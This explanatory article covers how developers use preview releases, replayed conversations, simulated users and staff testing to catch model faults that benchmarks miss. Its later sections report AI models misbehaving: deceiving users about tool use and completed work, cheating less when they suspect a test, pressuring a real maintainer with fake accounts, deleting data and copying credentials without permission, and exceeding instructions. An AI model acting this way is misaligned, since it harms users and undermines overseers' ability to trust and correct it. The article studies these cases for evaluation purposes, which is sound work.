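# Using preview releases of language models to find failures that benchmarks miss

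## What a model preview is and why benchmarks leave faults for it to find

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, a new version of the language model behind ChatGPT, users complained that it had become oddly overfamiliar. A check of its wording showed that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no drop in test scores had revealed the habit.

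GPT-5.1 was an ordinary release, so its users found the fault after the company had declared the model ready. A *preview* is meant to let users find such faults earlier. It is a version of a model that people outside the development team can use before the *final release*, which is the version the developer presents as finished and supports for general use. Before outsiders use a model, its developers rely heavily on *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets anyone compare two models on equal terms. For example, a benchmark could be five hundred school mathematics problems, each with a single number as its correct answer.

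The developer tests a *candidate*, a trained version of the model that it is considering for release. Every language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, which teaches it to continue a document. *Post-training* then shapes how it answers and acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Different signals may stand for correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer, and the weight the developer gives each one shapes the model's final behaviour.

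Other developers split the work into more steps. Apertus is a Swiss public project run by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) says that version 1.5 goes through supervised fine-tuning, more supervised fine-tuning on long documents, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and then training on pairs of answers where one is better. Any of these steps can introduce a fault, and a candidate usually includes several changes at once. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model, which can behave in ways that none of the adjustments caused alone.

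### What a benchmark leaves out

OpenAI treats its evaluation datasets as a proxy for how useful a model will be to its users. The proxy can fail in several unrelated ways, and each hides a different kind of fault.

The most obvious reason benchmarks miss faults is that their questions differ from the ones people ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real chatbot conversations on topic, user intent and form of answer. The benchmarks leaned towards science and fact lookup, while users wanted broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations. So a model might recall every figure in a climate report and still give bad advice to someone asking how to keep a top-floor flat cool in July. The study covers only climate change, and the size of the gap in other subjects is unknown.

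Benchmarks whose tasks come from the public can still cover some concepts poorly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, to identify which concepts a benchmark's tasks activate. In LMSYS Chatbot Arena, which grew out of visitors' own chats with models, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts. Discussion of factual accuracy and refusal of inappropriate requests were among the worst covered.

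Most benchmark tasks are also short: a question, an answer, and on to the next question. A session with a coding assistant can last all day. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its coding tool Claude Code so that it would discard the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug made the tool discard it again at every later turn. Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness and repetition. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and the staff's own use of the tool. A test that opens a fresh session and finishes within minutes could never have met it. (The fault lay in the product around the model. It shows what short tests miss, and is no evidence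 that models themselves get worse over a long conversation.)

Some requests make sense only within a conversation, so a benchmark of single questions can't test them. In the first trial of *NC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational moves, the models consistently failed at a very simple request of this kind. When asked to repeat what they had just said, they paraphrased it.

Benchmarks can also miss faults because of how they score replies. A rule that checks only the final answer ignores the language, tone and format of everything around it. In late August 2025, a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers made Claude occasionally drop Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. If Claude answered a sum with a Thai greeting followed by the right number, an automatic marker that picks out the number would give it full marks. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues*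 that its evaluations "simply didn't capture" what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Users of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from the same summer, also saw stray characters. The goblins went undetected for much the same reason, since mentioning a goblin doesn't make a correct explanation wrong.

Marking answers only as right or wrong also ignores how bad an error is, as *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) points out. A misplaced comma and an invented drug dose each lose one point. The paper also criticizes evaluations for often overlooking how much a model's answers vary. A model with a good average score can still give a bad answer to a user who asks only once.

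A benchmark run also fixes the model's instructions, the tools it may call and how long it may think. Users get the model under different conditions, which the developer can change after the test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions telling the model to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing the instructions line by line, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it. Benchmarking the same model through the API, which programmers use to send it requests directly, would not have revealed the problem, because the line was only in Claude Code.

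A benchmark can also have too few tasks to reveal a rare fault. Another of the 2025 server bugs sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests. On Google's cloud service the share stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, and a benchmark of a few thousand tasks will almost certainly not trigger a fault that rare. These averages can also hide how unevenly a fault affects users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic estimated that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

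The remaining problem grows with a benchmark's success, because developers who watch a score make choices that raise it. If a team trains ten candidate models and keeps the one with the best score, part of that model's lead will come from happening to suit the benchmark's tasks, and that part won't help a user who asks for something else. The score then overstates the model's ability, even though nobody has cheated. A cruder version of the problem is contamination, where a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data and the model can recall what it should have worked out. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* ranks this as perhaps the most fundamental weakness of current benchmarks. It cites a test built to keep its questions out of training data, on which the leading models of the time answered 10% correctly and human experts 90%. That gap at most suggests contamination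 in other benchmarks, since a new test can be hard for models for reasons unrelated to leaked answers.

### Faults that somebody had measured

Some of the faults that users complain about had shown up in testing, and the developer had decided to live with them.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had research under way on related problems, but it admitted a week later that none of the evaluations it used to decide on deployment tracked it.

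On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default thinking effort in Claude Code from "high" to "medium", because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence but made waits much shorter on most tasks. The company thought the shorter waits were worth the loss and explained the change to users inside the product. Users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default. On 7 April the company restored the higher default, and it now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

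Before the complaints of November 2025, OpenAI had no particular reason to count how often its models mentioned goblins. When it did count, the figure did not look especially alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed an even bigger rise.

If no test covered the fault, the developer needs a new one, but if a test did cover it and the developer accepted the result, another test adds nothing. In that case, users have shown how much the fault matters to them, and the developer has to revise its judgement of how serious it is. A team that treats every complaint as a gap in its benchmarks will spend its time measuring faults it already knew about.

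### GPT-2 and the ChatGPT research preview

The best-known early case of a developer holding back a language model was a response to possible misuse and had little to do with finding faults. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but released only a much smaller version. It said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might misuse the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. In May it called this approach *staged release*, meaning the gradual release of a family of models over time. The pauses between releases were meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss the consequences for society and evaluate the effects of each stage.

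The version released in February had 124 million parameters, and the one released in May had 355 million. OpenAI first gave these sizes as 117 million and 345 million, then revised them. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. The full model came out on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

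The research that OpenAI and its partners did during GPT-2's staged release concerned what people might do with a model that works. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and the small size of the last increase made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI also knew that GPT-2 repeated itself and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but finding more such faults was not the stated purpose of the staged release. It would have suited that purpose badly, because each stage before the last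 released a smaller version of the model, and a fault in a smaller version may not appear in the full one.

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022, according to the date on a post by co-founder Sam Altman reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. It was a free "research preview", which OpenAI (2022) said it released "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". The announcement listed the weaknesses OpenAI already knew about. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, was often too wordy, and could claim not to know an answer but then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded. OpenAI asked users to report problems that were not on the list.

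OpenAI openly asked the public to find faults that its own tests had missed. Users could report bad answers and content-filter mistakes through the interface, and a contest offered up to $500 in credits for useful feedback. The company was particularly interested in harmful answers that arise when nobody is trying to provoke them. It also guarded against misuse by filtering unsafe content, and it expected the filter to make mistakes.

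### Labelled previews in 2026

The label "preview" is now common, but the arrangements it covers share little besides the name. Google's previews are the easiest to follow because Google (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to the service that gives programmers access to its Gemini models. The list includes more than a dozen models and agents launched as previews between January and mid-October 2026, including systems for music, video and robotics. Google lets customers build finished products on a preview, usually charges for it, and promises at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing it. Google says it uses a different label, "experimental", for releases meant to gather feedback.

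A Google preview does not always lead to a final release. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appeared as a preview on 3 March 2026 and became generally available on 7 May. But Gemini 3 Pro, which appeared as a preview in November 2025, was shut down the following March and replaced by another preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon had no preview and went straight to general availability on 13 October. Google also acts on feedback about models that are not previews. Developers complained about wordy output from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was released as generally available, and Google responded with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

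Some developers use the word "preview" much as OpenAI did in 2022. On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company Tencent published Hy3 preview for anyone to download. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said the release would let the company gather feedback from users before the official launch, and Tencent (2026) named evaluation "beyond standard benchmarks" among the principles behind the model. Tencent says the final Hy3 followed feedback from more than 50 products. Also on 24 April, DeepSeek (2026) opened a preview of its V4 models to any programmer through its API. A preview can also simply be an unfinished model. In *Announcing Helium-1 Preview*, from January 2025, Kyutai presented a small model that handled six languages, promised more languages and better capabilities in the full version, and invited comments.

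In other cases the label is meant to keep most people out. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, to a short list of approved organisations because the model was skilled at breaking into computer systems. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), priority goes to companies and open-source maintainers whose software large parts of the internet depend on, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Less than three months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 first as a preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government, but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

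These restricted previews resemble the release of GPT-2 more than that of ChatGPT, and they are likely to expose different faults. A few dozen security teams looking for software vulnerabilities will learn a lot about how a model handles code, but they are much less likely to notice that it flatters lonely people or has started mentioning goblins.

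## What to test before anyone outside uses the model

People who try a preview will report only so many faults before they lose interest, so a developer should first look for the faults it can find without them. It can learn a lot by having the candidate model answer requests from old conversations or talk to another model that plays a user, and by asking experienced staff to try it. The developer also has to check for a few kinds of failure before anyone outside uses the model, because a single occurrence of any of them could do serious harm.

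### Replaying old conversations

A company with a model already in use has a good record of what people ask. In a *replay test*, the candidate model answers requests from past conversations with the earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Three of them published earlier work on the idea in December 2025.

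OpenAI starts with recent ChatGPT conversations from which software has removed identifying details. It picks user messages at random and deletes everything after each one, including the old model's reply. The candidate model then writes its own reply. If someone had spent ten messages planning a trip to Lisbon and then asked for the cheapest train from the airport, the candidate would get the whole conversation up to that question, including the old model's earlier answers, and write only the next reply.

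An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind already on the list, a grading model with fixed instructions counts the replies that show it, and OpenAI uses the count to forecast how often it will occur after release. If 20 in every 100,000 replayed replies contain harassment, OpenAI expects about the same rate in real use. After release, the same grading model checks real replies so that the company can measure how far off the forecast was.

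The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It left out business customers, programmers using the API, conversations with attached files, and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may not hold for these cases.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.67 in 100,000. That is accurate enough for a developer to know whether a problem is common or rare.

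OpenAI also compared replay with a set of "challenging prompts" that it already used in launch decisions. These are real requests that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent average use. In 13 cases, a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Predictions based on replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of these cases, while those based on the challenging prompts were right in 7, about the number expected by chance.

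Replay did less well when compared with simply assuming that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average across all 20. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but they can't tell before release which categories will have them.

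A few of the GPT-5.4 results show how uneven the forecasts were. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies, from Williams and colleagues.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
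| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, GPT-5.4 misled users about its use of tools three times as often as its predecessor, and replay predicted this increase almost exactly. In the last three rows, OpenAI forecast an improvement, but the model got worse. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as if it had searched for something.

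To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This ruled out differences in the model or the conversations, so any remaining error had to come from the test setup, such as tools that responded differently than they do in ChatGPT. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the part of the setup it suspects most.

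The forecasts in the table also came too late to inform the release. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved its setup and registered the set in the table on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the second set was still a fair test of the method.

Replay can also find faults that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the team later replayed GPT-5 conversations with that model, the audit found it, and the same audit would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but the evidence is one fairly common fault, found in hindsight.

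The audit looked only for misbehaviour, so it would probably have missed the goblins. But OpenAI points out that replay can measure any property of a model's replies. A developer could compare the old and new replies to the same requests and list the words whose use had grown most, without having to guess "goblin" in advance. This check would take little effort and might well have exposed the habit before GPT-5.1 came out.

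### What old conversations can't show

The people in a replay test can't react to the candidate. Nobody corrects it when it misunderstands a request, and nobody comes back the next evening because it flattered them. If it asks a sensible question instead of answering, the test ends there. The earlier answers in the conversation also come from the old model, so the test misses any habit that grows over a long exchange.

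Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. A single reply may therefore be enough to estimate how often most kinds of misbehaviour occur. It seems much less likely to be enough for a fault that consists of a changing relationship between a person and a model, such as emotional reliance, for which the forecast was three times too low. However, the setup caused most of the largest errors, so this error is weak evidence that the missing user caused it.

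Old requests are also a poor guide to new uses. If a candidate can do a week's bookkeeping and its predecessor couldn't, few old conversations will include that task. A random sample also contains few rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect its tests to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, pose a different problem because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. For about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, it gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model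 then tried to tell real session endings from simulated ones. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With the aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A developer with no earlier users can test its model on conversations from another company's users. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to their release. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 of them, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right about 64% of the time. WildChat is a much weaker guide than a developer's own recent data, and it may be weaker still for other companies' models, since its users were talking to ChatGPT.

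### Letting another model play the user

A simulated user can respond to the candidate model's replies, which the people in old conversations can't do. The developer writes a short description of a person and a goal, for example a customer who wants to move a flight, has lost the booking number and is in a hurry. A second model reads this and writes the customer's first message. The candidate replies, the second model answers in character, and the exchange continues until the customer's goal is met or the conversation reaches a set length. A program can then check whether the booking changed, and a grading model can check the transcript for rudeness, invented rules or forgotten details.

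Simulating users lets the developer generate as many whole conversations as it can pay for. It can run the same simulated customer against the old and new models, or make the customer change their mind halfway through. It can also test situations that would be cruel or dangerous to arrange with real people, such as a user having a mental health crisis.

The main weakness of a simulated customer is that it is only as strange as the developer's description. Language models tend to explain themselves clearly and patiently, whereas real people leave out important facts, paste in the wrong document, or give up silently. If both models come from the same company, they may share habits, so the simulated customer may not comment on a verbal tic that would irritate a person. It can also write that it is delighted with an answer, but that is no evidence that the answer would help anyone.

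A developer can check how much this matters by running its previous model with simulated users and comparing the results with what real users experienced. Suppose simulated customers managed to move their flights 90% of the time and real ones 70%. The developer would know not to trust the 90% figure. It might still be able to trust the simulation's ranking of two candidate models if earlier pairs had ranked in the same order with simulated and real users. The judge that OpenAI used for simulated tools would be a weaker check here, because a message can look human even if few people would send it.

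### Hands-on testing by staff

OpenAI calls its hands-on tests "vibe checks". It says experienced model designers spend significant time with each new model before launch. They know the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and they judge whether the model seems helpful, respectful and consistent with the spec. They have no fixed list of tasks, and OpenAI says taste plays a part.

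A person testing the model can notice a fault before anyone has a name for it. This makes a tester's opinion useful, even though it has perhaps a few conversations to support it and seems weak beside a forecast from a million. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

One drawback of internal testing is the small number of conversations. If ten testers hold thirty each, a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations will most likely not appear at all. The testers also differ from most users. They know how to phrase a request, they work in a few languages, and they are at work, so they probably won't ask the model for personal advice, such as whether to end a marriage. Staff who have used each version for months may also stop noticing a habit that a newcomer would notice at once.

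Hands-on testing is much more useful when the developer follows it with a replay test. If a tester suspects that the candidate agrees too easily, the developer can find several thousand old conversations in which someone stated a doubtful opinion, have both models answer, and count how often each one agrees. The counts help show whether the candidate does agree more often or the tester just happened to see unrepresentative answers. A measured difference is also harder to dismiss in a launch meeting than a tester's suspicion.

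### Models that suspect a test

These tests assume that a candidate behaves the same way in a test as it will with users. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a model may mention its suspicion in its answer or written reasoning, or the suspicion may be visible only in its internal activity. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves with users. OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

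A small experiment shows how large the effect could be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the author added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days on a very artificial task and calls it "very tentative".

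In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, a government body that tests models before release, reported the figure in December 2026. The figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, whether it then behaved differently, or how often it has such thoughts with ordinary users.

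In automated audits of the same model, Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring how suspicion of a test affects behavior. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge decided whether the suspicion had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gives almost no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the suspicion.

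Realistic requests should make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, because they remove the clues. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and say which were tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests correctly, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

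The researchers also read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. It mentioned being under evaluation 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming, 0.018% in real conversations, and 0.007% in replays. By this measure, the model treated replayed requests as ordinary use, but in this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. A new candidate has to continue conversations in another model's voice, and that mismatch might lead it to treat the replay as a test.

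Replay also depends on a grader that can recognise deception, often by reading the model's reasoning. This may become harder, because many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, documents this trend. If a future model leaves its intentions out of its reasoning, a replay test could wrongly show a fall in deception.

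### Faults that must not wait for a preview

A preview reveals a fault by letting it happen to somebody. That's acceptable for a goblin or a rambling answer, since the user loses a minute and the developer learns something. But developers should test for more harmful faults before the preview, such as the model helping somebody make a biological weapon, encouraging a suicidal person, or deleting a company's files while tidying up.

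At OpenAI, failures that would help a malicious user do direct harm can block a launch. Before a release, the company also tests answers about suicide and health, and checks whether its most advanced models could contribute to severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Requests that could trigger these failures are rare in ordinary conversations, so testers have to look for the failures on purpose, which is known as red teaming. This makes the tests some of the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

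Testing can't prove that a failure will never happen, so the developer also needs safeguards that limit the damage if one does, and a way to withdraw the model quickly. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and repairing its safeguards before it opened the GPT-5.6 preview. Anyone could download Tencent's Hy3 preview, and a developer can't take back a copy that is already on somebody else's computer, so the checks before a release like that matter much more.

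Tests can also do harm. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, a real person uninvolved in the test. No harm resulted, but AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. A developer that wants realistic tests of an agent faces the same conflict between realism and safety, and simulated tools are one way to avoid it.

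### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, the model was meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

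*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first.

A small preview would have been a poor way for OpenAI to find out how much either fault mattered in practice. People complain about what they notice, and a user who believes a false account of the work won't complain. A user whose agent has done something it shouldn't will probably notice eventually, but by then the agent has already sent the message or deleted the file. This second fault also gets worse as the model gets better at working alone, because fewer people watch each step. Keeping the model inside the company doesn't remove the danger,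 since OpenAI's own staff use its agents on real code. Jain said the company wanted its internal development to be safe too.

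## Choosing who uses the preview and on what terms

Once a candidate model has passed its internal tests, the developer has to decide who outside the company gets it first. Security firms, volunteers and casual users will find different faults, so the choice limits what the developer can learn. The terms of use also affect who takes part. Developers usually want to keep conversations so they can study what went wrong, and some people will stay away because their conversations would be kept.

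### The forms of preview

The table compares seven arrangements. Developers can combine them, for example by starting with a few partners and opening the model to everyone two weeks later.

| Form | Who it reaches | What the developer sees | Can it withdraw access? | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited partners | Organisations the developer picks | Detailed reports, and logs if the contract allows | Yes | Experts on good terms with the developer |
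| Opt-in test group | Existing users who volunteer | Logs, ratings, written reports | Yes | Enthusiasts who forgive faults |
| Small random share of users | A cross-section of current users | Their behaviour beside that of users on the old model | Yes | Leaves out people who don't use the product yet |
| Developer's own products | People doing whatever the product is for | Whole sessions, and what users do with the result | Yes | One product's tasks crowd out the rest |
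| Public labelled preview | Anyone who hears about it | Logs from its own service, public complaints | Yes, perhaps after a notice period | Early adopters who expect faults |
| Anonymous preview | Users of the site that hosts it | Logs if the terms allow, but little about who wrote them | Yes | People who want free use or enjoy a puzzle |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a powerful enough computer | Only what people choose to report | No | Skilled users, some running altered copies |

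When a developer gives the preview to a random share of users, their keenness to take part doesn't affect who gets it. If the developer also compares these users with others who still have the old model, it is running an *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns people to one version or the other by chance. But these users haven't volunteered, and someone who asks for help with a tax return may not know that an unfinished model is answering. This form therefore suits a candidate that the developer already believes to be safe.

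Anyone who downloads a model's *weights* (its parameters) can run it without the developer's help. Tencent released Hy3 preview this way and also tried Hy3 in its own products. The two forms complement each other. A hospital can run downloaded weights without patient details leaving the building, but Tencent will learn nothing from that use unless someone there reports back. In its own products, a company can see whether people kept or deleted a paragraph the model wrote.

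Anonymous previews also take place on Arena, the site where visitors vote between two models' answers and where developers can try out private variants.

### Why the mix of users matters

*Selection bias* arises when the people who take part in a test differ from the people the tester wants to know about. Suppose a model gets 1% of programming requests badly wrong and 5% of requests for help with letters. If programmers send 95% of the requests in the preview, the developer will measure a failure rate of 1.2%. After the final release, programmers might send only 30% of the requests, and the rate would rise to 3.8% without any change in the model.

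The developer can correct for this if it knows what each request was for. It multiplies the failure rate for each kind of request by that kind's expected share of real use, then adds the results. In the example, 0.3 × 1% plus 0.7 × 5% gives the true 3.8%. The correction can't account for groups of users who are missing from the preview. It also assumes that the letter-writers who joined resemble those who didn't, but people who sign up for an unfinished model are probably better than average at getting good answers from one.

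The choice of users can affect which failures a company finds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the preview, includes forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful GPT-5.6 model. When Sol replayed ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did. When it replayed coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. These are different kinds of misbehaviour, and a company that had looked only at ChatGPT would have missed the one that got worse. OpenAI adds that its staff's sessions differ from customers' use and don't directly measure safety outside the company.

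### GPT-5.6 and its invited partners

OpenAI opened the preview of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June 2026. It had shown the US government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. The government was concerned about cybersecurity, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026). Partners could use the models through the API and through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Because the preview did not initially include ChatGPT, it was poorly suited to finding out how the models treat people who are lonely or ill.

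Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI says only that it had told the government they were taking part. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes them as selected or approved by the government. Who chose them affects what the preview could find. A government worried about hacking will favour organisations it trusts with a dangerous tool, whereas a developer looking for faults needs people who work in as many ways as possible.

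OpenAI wanted to find where its safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. As a GPT-5.6 model generates an answer, automatic classifiers check it for signs of help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If they find any in a higher-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation and determines whether to withhold the answer. Repeated warnings can lead to a review of the whole account. But attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. For example, an engineer who has just repaired a security hole may want a program that attacks it, to test the repair. OpenAI told partners to expect some wrongful blocks and delays, and said their feedback would help it reduce these before the wider release.

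Trusted partners are well suited to helping OpenAI study its system's blocks. OpenAI can't easily tell whether a blocked stranger is a criminal or an engineer doing legitimate work, but a block on a partner whose work it knows is much more likely to be a mistake. However, according to DeepLearning.AI's article, the approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, which would have produced fewer of the blocks that OpenAI wanted to study.

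The preview system card had already disclosed several serious faults. All three of its detailed examples came from OpenAI's automatic monitoring of its own staff's use:

- A user told Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved changes might be gone.
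- Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it had not.
- When a job couldn't read its files, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised that.

OpenAI attributes this behaviour partly to the model's greater persistence, especially when it is set to think hardest. It says the behaviour remains rare and advises people to supervise the model during long coding tasks. Disclosing this was fair to the partners, who could keep Sol away from anything they couldn't risk losing. The disclosure may also have affected their reports, since people who have read a list of faults will look for them. OpenAI handled this sensibly in 2022 by publishing ChatGPT's known weaknesses and asking for problems not on the list.

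OpenAI agreed to the restriction but objected to making it a lasting arrangement. It argued that such a government access process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack. It accepted a short delay as the surest way to a broad release, while working with the government on a repeatable process for later models.

OpenAI and the government were closer than this suggests. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. But it rejected a standing role for the government in deciding who gets access. The government's case was also reasonable, because a developer can switch off a model it hosts but can't undo a break-in the model has already helped with.

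### What changed by July

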